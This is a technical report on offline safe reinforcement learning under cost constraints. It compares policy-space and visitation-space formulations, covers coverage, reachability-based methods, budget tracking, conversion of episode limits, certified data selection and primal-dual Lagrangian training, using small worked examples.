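# Offline safe reinforcement learning with cost constraints: optimising the policy or the visitation distribution

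## The problem and its two formulations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Safe reinforcement learning also attaches a cost to decisions and limits the cost the agent may accumulate on average. In the offline version, the agent cannot experiment and must learn its policy (its rule for choosing actions) only from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their outcomes. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, motivate the setting with self-driving cars and factory robots, where some behaviour can damage the machine or its surroundings. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, add healthcare to these examples.

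Researchers write this problem in two ways. The policy-space formulation solves for the policy directly. The visitation-space formulation solves for a table of how often a policy visits each state-action pair, then recovers the policy by dividing each entry by the total for its state. Both give the same optimal policy, but they are very different optimisation problems, because reward, cost and dynamics are all linear in the visitation table and all nonlinear in the policy.

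### Constrained Markov decision processes

The standard model for both is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a probability $p_0(s)$ of starting in each state, and a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Each state-action pair has a reward $R(s,a)$ and a cost $C(s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives step $t$ a weight of $\gamma^t$, so later steps count for less. The model also includes a cost limit $b$.

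A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a probability for each action in each state. Its expected reward and expected cost are

$$J_R(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ turns each discounted sum into a weighted average per step, so a policy that pays 1 at every step has $J_C=1$. A limit of 5 on the discounted sum, with $\gamma=0.9$, is a limit of 0.5 on this scale. The policy-space formulation is then

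$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le b.$$

The formulation is essentially the same when a problem has several costs, each with its own limit. Some papers write the constraint as a lower limit instead of an upper one. Ko and colleagues, for example, require auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 to stay above a threshold. Subtracting each of these rewards and the threshold from 1 turns this constraint into a cost limit.

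The policies here are stationary, meaning that the action probabilities depend on the current state and not on the time or the history. That restriction loses nothing. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* establishes that stationary policies are optimal for the discounted constrained problem, even with countably many states and actions. Randomness is another matter, and a problem with a single state is enough to show why. The agent has three actions, and the cost limit is 0.5:

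| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Always choosing A gives the highest reward, but its cost is twice the limit. Always choosing B is safe and gives a reward of 0.8. The optimal policy chooses A and B half the time each, for a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.5, which is exactly the limit. No deterministic policy can match this, because the best one within the limit always chooses B. This report calls the example the three-action problem.

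The limit applies to the expected cost over both runs and steps, so a policy can meet it while incurring a large cost on some runs and none on the others.

### From a policy to its visitation distribution

The visitation distribution of a policy collects the discounted frequency of every state-action pair in one table:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

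Its entries are non-negative and sum to one. (Other names for it are occupancy measure and stationary distribution.) A way to picture it is to suppose that the run stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$; then $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the last step before stopping took action $a$ in state $s$. Expected reward and cost become plain weighted sums,

$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)R(s,a),\qquad J_C(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)C(s,a),$$

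so both are linear in $d$. All the time structure of the problem has gone into the table.

Not every table of non-negative numbers summing to one is the visitation distribution of some policy. An agent cannot spend all its time in a state that it has no way of reaching. The condition that rules such tables out is the flow constraint, and Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, derive it by separating the first step from the rest. At step 0 the agent is in state $s$ with probability $p_0(s)$. At any later step it is in $s$ because one step earlier it was in some state $s'$, took some action $a'$, and moved to $s$ with probability $P(s\mid s',a')$. Weighting each step by its discount and adding up gives, for every state $s$,

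$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

The left side is the total visitation of $s$. The right side is the inflow, which is the mass that starts in $s$ plus the mass that transitions into it, discounted by one step. There is one equation per state and one unknown per state-action pair, and the remaining freedom corresponds to the choice of actions. Adding the equations over all states gives $m=(1-\gamma)+\gamma m$ for the total mass $m$, so $m=1$.

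For undiscounted problems ($\gamma=1$), Lee and colleagues define $d$ as the long-run average frequency of each state-action pair. The start term then drops out of the flow constraint, and a separate constraint is needed to make the entries of $d$ sum to one.

### From a visitation distribution back to a policy

Going the other way takes one division per state:

$$\pi_d(a\mid s)=\frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}d(s,a')}.$$

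Running the recovered policy $\pi_d$ reproduces the same $d$. Let $d(s)$ be the total visitation of state $s$, so that $d(s,a)=d(s)\,\pi_d(a\mid s)$. With $\pi_d$ fixed, substituting this into the flow constraint gives a system of linear equations in $d(s)$, one per state. The true state visitation of $\pi_d$ satisfies the same system, because every policy's visitation satisfies the flow constraint. The system has exactly one solution when $\gamma<1$, so $d(s)$ equals the true state visitation of $\pi_d$.

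The division fails in states that $d$ never visits, because the denominator is zero, so the policy there can be chosen freely. Ko and colleagues assign equal probabilities to all actions in those states, while *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026), restating a theorem from Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes, leaves the policy arbitrary. Policies and visitation distributions therefore correspond one-to-one only on the states visited, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) limits the correspondence to states reachable from the start. The choice of policy in unvisited states does not affect expected reward or cost. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) likewise notes that, in episodes of fixed length, expected loss depends on a policy only through its visitation distribution, so policies that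 share one count as a single point. When $d$ is estimated, the choice may matter, since the deployed policy may reach states to which the estimate assigned no visits.

With the correspondence in hand, the constrained problem becomes a linear programme, the maximisation of a linear function under linear equations and inequalities:

$$\max_{d\ge 0}\;\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)R(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}d(s,a)C(s,a)\le b\quad\text{and the flow constraint for every } s.$$

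Lee and colleagues take this programme from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes, and the visitation-space methods all derive from it. Dividing each entry of its solution $d$ by the total for that state gives an optimal policy for the original problem. The three-action problem has only one state, so $d$ and $\pi$ coincide and the flow constraint requires only that the three entries sum to one. The programme then maximises $d(A)+0.8\,d(B)$ subject to $d(A)\le 0.5$.

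### Why the feasible sets have different shapes

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The visitation distributions that satisfy the flow constraint form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid, because they are defined by linear equations and non-negativity. The cost limit adds one more linear inequality, which keeps only the part of the polytope that lies in a half-space. That part is also a convex polytope, and it is the feasible set of the visitation-space formulation.

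The cut also explains why optimal policies under a constraint can be random. A linear function on a polytope attains its maximum at a corner. The corners of the uncut polytope correspond to deterministic policies, so ordinary reinforcement learning always has a deterministic optimal policy. The cut creates new corners along the polytope's edges, each a mixture of two old corners. In the three-action problem, the polytope is a triangle with corners A, B and C. The cut at $d(A)=0.5$ removes corner A and creates two new corners, one halfway between A and B and the other halfway between A and C. The optimum is the corner between A and B.

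Policies do not behave this way, since averaging two safe policies can produce an unsafe one. Suppose a driver meets up to two junctions. The correct turn at either junction ends the trip at no cost. A wrong turn at the first leads to the second, and a wrong turn there incurs a cost. If the driver goes wrong with probability $p_1$ at the first junction and $p_2$ at the second, the expected cost is $p_1p_2$ in suitable units. With a limit of 0.25, the policies $(p_1,p_2)=(1,\,0.25)$ and $(0.25,\,1)$ are both feasible, each with a cost of 0.25. Their midpoint, $(0.625,\,0.625)$, has a cost of about 0.39, which exceeds the limit.

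Averaging the two visitation distributions instead has no such effect. The first policy always reaches the second junction and the second policy reaches it a quarter of the time, so the average reaches it with frequency 0.625. Both policies go wrong twice with frequency 0.25, and so does the average. Dividing, as in the previous section, gives $p_1=0.625$ and $p_2=0.25/0.625=0.4$. This single policy has a cost of 0.25 and differs from the midpoint. At the second junction, the average gives more weight to the policy that arrives there more often, which is the careful one, whereas averaging the action probabilities weights the two policies equally.

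The example follows Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who use it in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* to prove that the constraint set need not be convex. They require a utility to stay above a floor, which is equivalent here to an upper limit on $p_1p_2$. Two of their policies have $p_1p_2$ of about 0.08, under a limit of 0.1, but the policy midway between them has 0.25 and violates the limit. Their proof uses softmax parameters (unrestricted numbers that a formula with exponentials turns into probabilities), but because the example is symmetric, the midpoint in parameters is also the midpoint in probabilities, so the result holds for both. The same network of junctions shows that reward is not concave in the policy. If a wrong turn followed by a correct one is rewarded, two of their policies earn 9/16 and 1/16, an average of 5/16, but the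 policy halfway between them earns only 4/16.

Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, mix policies in a way that keeps the cost linear: they draw one policy at random at the start and follow it for the whole trajectory. The visitation distribution of such a mixture is the average of the individual ones, so the mixtures fill exactly their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them all. In the junction example, a single coin toss before departure gives a cost of 0.25, whereas a fresh toss at each junction gives 0.39. However, the agent has to remember its toss. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for this memory in problems with a fixed number of steps. Their algorithm averages the visitation distributions of the policies it has run and extracts a single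 policy from the average, which they prove is also safe. They also point out that the convexity they use depends on allowing every stochastic policy. If only deterministic policies are allowed, just the three corners of the triangle in the three-action problem remain.

The two formulations describe the same problem in different variables, related by a non-linear but invertible map. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* calls this hidden convexity, because the change of variables makes a problem convex that does not look it. The problem stays convex when a convex penalty on the distance between $d$ and another distribution is added to the objective, and density-ratio methods exploit this.

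Ding and colleagues give three reasons to optimise the policy directly: it works on the quantities of interest themselves, it copes with large state and action spaces by representing the policy with a neural network, and it can estimate gradients by simulating the policy. Only the third reason is lost offline, where there is no simulator. Large state spaces remain a serious problem for the linear programme, which has an unknown for every state-action pair. Its convexity also does not fully carry over to large problems. Milosevic and Scherf note that the map from policy parameters to visitation distributions is highly non-convex. A network that outputs a density ratio raises a similar difficulty, because the problem is convex in the ratio but training adjusts the network's weights.

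### The limit binds at the optimum

Convexity implies that if every policy that maximises reward without regard to cost exceeds the cost limit $b$, then every constrained optimum has a cost of exactly $b$. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a one-paragraph proof for finite discounted CMDPs with at least one feasible policy.

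Suppose that some constrained optimum $d^*$ had a cost strictly below $b$. Let $d^R$ be the visitation distribution of an unconstrained reward optimum, whose cost is above $b$ by assumption. The reward of $d^R$ must be strictly higher than that of $d^*$; if they were equal, $d^*$ would be an unconstrained optimum that meets the limit, and the assumption excludes those. Now mix the two:

$$d_t=(1-t)\,d^*+t\,d^R,\qquad 0<t\le 1.$$

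By convexity $d_t$ is the visitation distribution of some policy. By linearity its reward is higher than that of $d^*$ for every such $t$. Its cost is also linear in $t$, and it stays within the limit as long as

$$t\le\frac{b-J_C(d^*)}{J_C(d^R)-J_C(d^*)},$$

where $J_C(d)$ is the expected cost under $d$. The right side is positive, so there is a feasible policy with more reward than $d^*$. That contradicts the optimality of $d^*$.

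The same steps apply to the three-action problem. The supposed optimum is action B alone, with reward 0.8 and cost 0, and $d^R$ is action A alone. The bound on $t$ is $0.5/1=0.5$. Mixing in A up to that bound raises the reward to 0.9, the true optimum.

The result requires two conditions. First, every unconstrained optimum must exceed the cost limit; otherwise, a constrained optimum may leave part of the budget unused. Second, the mixture $d_t$ must correspond to a policy the agent can adopt. Fan and colleagues extend the result to a restricted class of policies, such as those a particular neural network can represent, only when that class attains the same optimum as the full set. The result fails, for example, when the three-action problem is restricted to deterministic policies, because the best feasible one is B, which incurs no cost.

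The result is a problem for offline learning because a constrained optimum leaves no slack for errors. If an algorithm places its policy exactly at the limit according to an estimated cost, any underestimate means that the policy will violate the constraint when deployed.

### The dataset, distribution shift and coverage

So far, the transition probabilities $P$ have been treated as known. With known $P$ and a moderate number of states, standard software can solve the linear programme. In the offline problem, the learner instead has a dataset of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and cost, and the next state. Lee and colleagues allow the records to come from one or more unknown policies. $d^D(s,a)$ denotes the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. The policy that generated the data does not have to be safe. Hong and colleagues, for instance,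 assume that the problem has a feasible solution, but not that the data policy is feasible.

What connects the data to other policies is the density ratio,

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)},$$

the visitation frequency under the policy of interest divided by the frequency in the data. Wherever the data contain every pair that the policy visits, the expected cost of the policy is a reweighted average over the records:

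$$\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,C(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}d^D(s,a)\,w(s,a)\,C(s,a).$$

The same holds for reward, and also for the flow constraint because each record's next state is a sample from $P$. A visitation-space method can therefore solve for $w$ instead of $d$ and estimate every term of the problem from the dataset.

The difficulty is distribution shift, the mismatch between the state-action pairs that a candidate policy would produce and those in the data. The mismatch can extend far beyond the decisions on which the candidate differs from the policy that produced the data. A second small problem, the two-road problem, isolates this effect. The agent makes its only choice at the start, at no cost. One road leads to a state where the agent stays for ever at a cost of 1 per step, and the other leads to a state where it stays for ever at a cost of 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and the policy that produced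 the data took the costly road 10% of the time.

The start state has total visitation $1-\gamma=0.1$, since the agent is there only at step 0. The remaining 0.9 goes to whichever state the road leads to. The table compares the data with a policy that always takes the costly road.

| State and action | Data, $d^D$ | Always the costly road, $d$ | Density ratio, $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, choose costly road | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
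| Start, choose free road | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| On the costly road | 0.09 | 0.9 | 10 |
| On the free road | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

The two policies differ in only one state, at one time step. But 90% of the new policy's visitation is in a state where it has no decision left to make, and that state appears in the data only a tenth as often as the new policy would visit it.

Coverage measures how well the data contain what a policy would do. Ko and colleagues define it by the largest density ratio,

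$$C^\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)},$$

where a small value means good coverage and the smallest possible value is 1, for a policy whose visitation matches the data exactly. In the two-road problem, always taking the costly road has $C^\pi=10$, and always taking the free road has $C^\pi=1/0.9$, or about 1.11. Had the data policy never taken the costly road, the denominator would be zero and $C^\pi$ infinite: no quantity of such data would contain any evidence about what lies along it. The ratio also compounds over successive decisions. A policy that three times in a row insists on an action to which the data policy gave a probability of 0.1 has a ratio of 1,000 by the third, if there is no other way to reach that point.

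A single badly covered pair can determine this maximum even when the policy rarely visits it. Hong and colleagues therefore use a milder measure for the visitation of candidate policies, the root mean square of $w$ under the data distribution. For the costly road, this is $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2.

A guarantee also depends on which policies the data must cover. Hong and colleagues assume a bound on the ratio for every candidate policy, because their algorithm estimates the costs of the intermediate policies it produces. Ko and colleagues assume a bound for only one optimal policy. The difference is large for data from careful human operators, which may cover a good and safe policy well but contain almost nothing about the reckless intermediate policies an algorithm could produce.

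## Choosing the cost limit and checking the data

A limit on expected cost restricts only the average. An agent with zero cost in 90% of episodes and a cost of 200 in the rest meets a limit of 20, as does an agent that incurs 20 in every episode. The only guarantee about bad episodes comes from Markov's inequality. If costs are never negative and average at most 20, then at most 10% of episodes can cost 200 or more. Lowering that bound to 1% would require a limit of 2, which would also exclude the agent that always incurs 20.

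A designer who wants to limit the probability of an event can often do so through the cost. If the first crash in an episode costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected undiscounted cost is the probability of a crash, and a limit of 0.01 allows crashes in at most 1% of episodes. The state then has to record whether a crash has already happened.

### Forbidding every violation

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, argue that safety-critical industry cannot accept a limit on the average. Their method, FISOR, aims for zero violations in every state. It uses a function $h(s)$ that is positive where a state violates the constraint and at most zero elsewhere, and it looks for the policy whose worst future state is least bad:

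$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\max_{t\ge 0}h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

A state is feasible if $V_h^*(s)\le 0$, which means that some policy starting from that state can avoid violations forever. A car going too fast to stop before a wall is in an infeasible state, even though it hasn't hit the wall yet. Control theorists use the term reachability analysis for calculating which states are feasible.

Offline, FISOR learns $V_h^*$ by working backwards through the recorded transitions. The value of an action, $Q_h(s,a)$, is fitted to

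$$(1-\gamma)h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),V_h(s')\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Taking the minimum over all actions in $s'$ could select an action that the data do not contain and that only looks safe through estimation error. FISOR therefore fits $V_h$ with an asymmetric squared loss, which pulls it towards the lowest values among the recorded actions.

The policy imitates the data with different weights in the two regions. In feasible states, actions with $Q_h>0$ get zero weight, and the other actions get more weight the higher their expected reward. In infeasible states, the weights ignore reward and are higher for actions that reduce future violation. A diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise, is trained on the weighted data. At each time step, the model generates 16 actions, and the agent takes the one with the lowest $Q_h$.

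An ordinary cost limit of zero is sensitive to estimation error. Expected future cost is never negative, so a safe state must have an estimate of exactly zero, and the smallest upward error makes it look unsafe. Because $h$ can be negative, a safe state's estimate can sit below zero, and a small upward error need not make the state look unsafe. When Zheng and colleagues identified the feasible region from expected cost instead, the normalised reward on one driving task, CarRun, fell from 0.73 to −0.33.

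FISOR has no cost budget, so it cannot trade cost for reward. Where the agent can still avoid every violation, FISOR maximises reward only among the actions that keep it free of violations, so it must forgo every useful route if they all incur some cost. It still incurs violations in practice. On CarPush2, a robot task with an evaluation limit of 10, its average episode cost was about 9.

Part of the gap comes from errors in $Q_h$. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, measured these errors for FOCAL, a successor to FISOR that learns the feasible region in the same way. On three tasks, the learned function had classified the action as feasible in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation. Random transitions are a further problem because the fit averages over next states. Keswani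 and colleagues set $h$ to −1 in safe states and 25 in violations. If an action leads to a violation at the next step with probability $p$ and otherwise the agent stays safe from then on, the value is about $26p-1$, so the action counts as feasible whenever $p$ is below about 4%.

FOCAL differs from FISOR mainly in how it trains the policy. FISOR's weights are exponentials of estimated advantages, so errors in those estimates can affect the update exponentially. FOCAL instead moves each generated action directly towards higher estimated reward in feasible states, or lower estimated violation in infeasible ones, while keeping it close to the recorded action. It also replaces FISOR's diffusion model with a network that produces an action in one pass, which cut the time for 1,000 steps on one task from about 18 seconds to 1.43 seconds.

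### Tracking a remaining budget

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) extends reachability to cumulative cost by adding the agent's remaining budget $\beta$ to the state. Let $Q_C^*(s,a)$ be the lowest expected discounted future cost that any policy can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $V_C^*(s)$ be the lowest achievable from $s$. The agent maximises reward using only actions with $Q_C^*(s,a)\le\beta$, which are those that still let it finish within budget in expectation.

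In a deterministic environment, the budget starts at the discounted limit, $b/(1-\gamma)$, and changes to

$$\beta'=\frac{\beta-C(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

after each step. The division by $\gamma$ reflects the lower weight of later costs. In the three-action problem with $\gamma=0.9$, the starting budget is 5, and the agent may choose A whenever at least 1 remains. If it does so at every opportunity and otherwise chooses B, it takes A six times, is left with 0.59, and waits until the unspent budget has grown enough to take A again on the twelfth step. Its reward is just under 0.9, nearly the optimum that the earlier policy reached by randomising, and it stays within the limit on every run.

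With random transitions, this update can leave the agent in a state from which no policy fits the remaining budget. Brahmanage and Kumar replace it with

$$\beta'=V_C^*(s')+\frac{\beta-Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

Each possible next state receives a budget equal to the minimum future cost from that state plus an equal share of the slack. An unlucky transition therefore increases the budget to cover costs that the agent can no longer avoid. The guarantee holds only in expectation, as in an ordinary CMDP, so some runs can exceed the original limit.

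The rule can also be stricter than the CMDP. It cannot reserve slack for the next states where it would increase reward the most, and it forbids an action that is too costly for the current budget even if the policy would rarely choose it. When Brahmanage and Kumar compared their method with the exact linear-programming solution in a noisy grid world, the resulting loss was small and vanished as the noise fell. All of these guarantees assume exact values of $Q_C^*$ and $V_C^*$, which an offline learner has to estimate.

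### Converting an episode limit

Designers usually state a limit as a total per episode, without discounting, whereas the optimisation uses the normalised discounted limit $b$. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the second half of the conversion: $b$ is $1-\gamma$ times the discounted limit. The first half, from an episode total to a discounted total, depends on when the costs occur. If a limit of $L$ is spread evenly over $T$ steps, then

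$$b=\frac{L}{T}\,(1-\gamma^T).$$

For a limit of 20 over 1,000 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted limit is 2 and $b=0.02$. Using 20 as the discounted limit gives $b=0.2$, which is ten times too loose and allows an episode cost of 200 when the cost is spread evenly over the steps. Using 20 as $b$ itself removes the constraint if no step can cost more than 1, because the normalised cost then never exceeds 1.

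Even the correct conversion can fail if the costs are bunched together. The table shows three patterns, to be compared with an episode limit of 20 and a discounted limit of 2:

| Costs over 1,000 steps | Episode cost | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 at every step | 20 | 2.0 |
| 1 at each of the first 20 steps | 20 | 18.2 |
| 1 at each of the last 500 steps | 500 | 0.65 |

The last pattern's cost is 25 times the episode limit, yet it still meets the discounted limit. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 corrects this, because the pattern's discounted cost becomes 239, against a converted limit of about 13. The undiscounted formulation of Lee and colleagues avoids the conversion from episode to discounted cost. With either formulation, the episode and discounted costs are both worth computing for every recorded trajectory, because no single conversion will be reliable if they are only weakly related.

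### Is there a safe policy in the data?

The simplest check is the share of trajectories whose cost is under the limit. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) reports shares between 9% and 52% across its benchmark datasets. Trajectories with no cost are much rarer. They make up less than 3% of the three datasets that Keswani and colleagues checked for them, so a method that aims for zero violations has few complete examples to learn from.

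A large share of trajectories within the limit does not prove that a safe policy exists. If the agent from the opening example had produced all the data, 90% of the trajectories would have zero cost, but the policy's average cost would still be 20, above a limit of 10. If the costly episodes happen by chance, imitating only the zero-cost ones reproduces the same policy.

A better check is to estimate the lowest cost that any policy supported by the data can achieve. Brahmanage and Kumar's first training step does this by running an offline learning algorithm that minimises cost and ignores reward. The limit is attainable only if

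$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim p_0}\big[V_C^*(s_0)\big]\le b.$$

If the estimate is above $b$, either the task does not allow so low a cost or the data do not contain the behaviour that achieves it. An estimate at or below $b$ is weaker evidence that the limit can be met, because the minimisation favours actions whose cost is underestimated. The density ratio of the lowest-cost policy should therefore also be checked, because a very large maximum means that the estimate depends on a few records. If the average cost of the data is below the limit, there is much less reason for concern, since the data policy is then feasible and has a density ratio of 1 everywhere.

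### Slack and the size of the multiplier

It also matters how far below the limit a policy can get. Slater's condition requires a policy $\bar\pi$ with some slack $\xi>0$, so that $J_C(\bar\pi)\le b-\xi$. Many algorithms handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a price on cost, and maximise $J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-b)$. At an optimal price $\lambda^*$, the maximum equals $J_R^*$, the best reward within the limit. No policy can exceed this maximum, including $\bar\pi$, so

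$$J_R^*\ge J_R(\bar\pi)+\lambda^*\xi,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \lambda^*\le\frac{J_R^*-J_R(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

In the three-action problem, always choosing B earns 0.8 with a slack of 0.5, and the optimum is 0.9. The bound is $0.1/0.5=0.2$, exactly the penalty per unit of cost at which A and B are equally attractive.

With a limit of zero there is no slack, and every $\lambda$ from 0.2 upwards is optimal. An algorithm that raises $\lambda$ whenever its cost estimate is above the limit could then raise it indefinitely, because the true cost can never fall below zero to bring $\lambda$ back down. Small slack causes a milder version of this problem. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound on $\lambda$ is at most $1/\xi$. For $b=0.02$, a lowest-cost policy that costs 0.005 gives a bound of about 67, while one that costs 0.015 gives 200. When $\lambda$ is that large, a small error in estimated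 cost outweighs most differences in reward.

### Training only on the cheapest trajectories

One remedy for a dataset with much unsafe behaviour is to discard the unsafe trajectories. Keswani and colleagues tested this by retraining FOCAL on only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost in three robot-locomotion datasets. Reward is scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest episode returns in the full dataset.

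| Task | Trajectories kept | Their average cost | Reward, cheapest 20% | Reward, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 449 | 10.46 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Hopper | 448 | 18.87 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| HalfCheetah | 499 | 10.79 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The measured cost was zero in every case, with or without the filter, so the filter did not measurably improve safety, and on two tasks it lost much of the reward. Even the lowest-cost fifth of each dataset had an average cost above the evaluation limit of 10, so FOCAL was still learning from violations and achieved a lower cost than the data it imitated.

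The experiment does not separate the effect of losing unsafe examples from the effect of having less data. Only HalfCheetah has a comparison close to a control. With a random 25% of the trajectories, FOCAL's reward was 0.90, slightly less than with the 20% that had the lowest cost. For the other two tasks, either effect could explain the fall.

### Certifying a safe selection

Haroon and Fleming propose a way to select safe trajectories when nobody can specify a cost for each step. Their method needs two kinds of judgement: which of two short clips is safer, and whether an episode went over the cost limit. They train a network on the comparisons to give each state a safety score, then rank every trajectory in the dataset by its average score. In the experiments, they generated both kinds of judgement from the benchmark's cost function, so the method has not yet been tested with human labellers.

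To decide how much of the ranking to keep, the method draws 200 trajectories at random and labels each as over the limit (unsafe) or under it. It begins with the top 15% of the ranking, which contains about 30 of the labelled trajectories. It uses a statistical test to calculate how likely so few unsafe labels would be if more than 25% of the selection were unsafe. The selection passes if this probability is at most 10%, which with 30 labels means no more than four unsafe ones. The method then tries larger selections in a fixed order, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last one that passed. The policy learns by imitating that selection.

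The method has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe. This guarantee is distribution-free, so it holds regardless of how costs are distributed or how good the scores are. Poor scores only make certification less likely. If the top 15% fails, the method certifies nothing and returns a conservative selection, reported as uncertified.

More labels make certification more likely only when a small enough share of the top-ranked data is unsafe. On PointGoal1, a navigation task, 200 labels give a 66% chance of certification and 360 give 90%. On Hopper, more than a quarter of even the top selection is unsafe, so no number of labels would make a certificate likely. A certificate on such a dataset also deserves little trust. On Ant, for example, fewer than 1% of repeated draws led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong.

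The method certified four of 15 tasks, and its policies met the average cost limit on 12, including some it had not certified. Imitating all the truly safe trajectories, which requires a label for each one, also met the limit on 12. On two of the tasks where the limit was not met, PointButton2 and PointCircle2, imitating those trajectories still produced average costs of 32.9 and 44.2, above the limit of 25, so better filtering would not have helped.

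The certificate applies only to the training data and does not bound the policy's cost. A selection in which 25% of episodes are unsafe could have an average cost of 50 if each unsafe episode cost 200. Imitation also introduces errors. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the resulting policy had a cost of 58.9 against a limit of 20.

Certified data can still help other algorithms. The Constrained Decision Transformer is a sequence model that takes a target cost as an input. When trained on the full data from the four certified tasks, it exceeded the limit by nearly 50% on the two navigation tasks, and lowering its target to a fifth of the limit did not fix this. Haroon and Fleming then retrained it on selections from the four tasks' data, and all 36 runs were within the limit.

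## Optimising the policy with a Lagrange multiplier

The most common way to solve the policy-space formulation is to adjust the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ until the policy meets the limit. At a fixed price, the learner maximises the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-b\big).$$

This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $R-\lambda C$, because the term $\lambda b$ does not depend on the policy. Any offline algorithm for unconstrained problems can therefore optimise the policy. The remaining tasks are to find the right value of $\lambda$ and to get one deployable policy from the many that the search produces.

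### The primal-dual loop

The standard algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy $\pi$ for the reward $R-\lambda C$.
2. Estimate the new policy's expected cost, $\hat J_C(\pi)$, from the data.
3. Move the multiplier: $\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C(\pi)-b)\}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

This is a primal-dual method, with the policy as the primal variable and the multiplier as the dual variable. Some versions solve step 1 completely in every round, and others take only a few gradient steps on it.

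In the three-action problem, action A has a penalised reward of $1-\lambda$, while B's is 0.8 for every $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below 0.2, the learner picks A, which incurs twice the allowed cost. When $\lambda$ is above 0.2, it picks B, which incurs no cost. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\eta=0.06$. Each round with A raises $\lambda$ by 0.03, so the learner picks A seven times and $\lambda$ reaches 0.21. It then picks B, which lowers $\lambda$ to 0.18, and alternates between A and B from then on. With a smaller step, $\lambda$ oscillates less, but the policy still switches between entirely A and entirely B.

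The price itself is fine. For each $\lambda$, the highest value of the Lagrangian is

$$\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)=\max\{1-\lambda,\;0.8\}+0.5\lambda,$$

and its minimum over $\lambda$ is 0.9, at $\lambda=0.2$. That equals the best reward within the limit, so there is no duality gap. The gap vanishes in general, given Slater's condition, because the Lagrangian is linear in the visitation distribution and the feasible visitation distributions form a convex set.

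### Why the last policy can still be wrong

The same linearity means that at $\lambda=0.2$, where A and B are equally good, every mixture of them is equally good too. The optimal policy is one of these mixtures, but maximising the Lagrangian does not identify it because the others have the same value. An algorithm that returns a deterministic policy will never return it.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues give a starker example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, as an undiscounted long-run average, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing each move by tossing a fair coin is optimal. Each region's requirement has its own multiplier,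 with an optimal value of 1. The reward for a step at the base is also 1, so with these multipliers every step adds the same amount to the Lagrangian, wherever the agent is. Every policy therefore maximises the Lagrangian, including one that stays in the first region forever.

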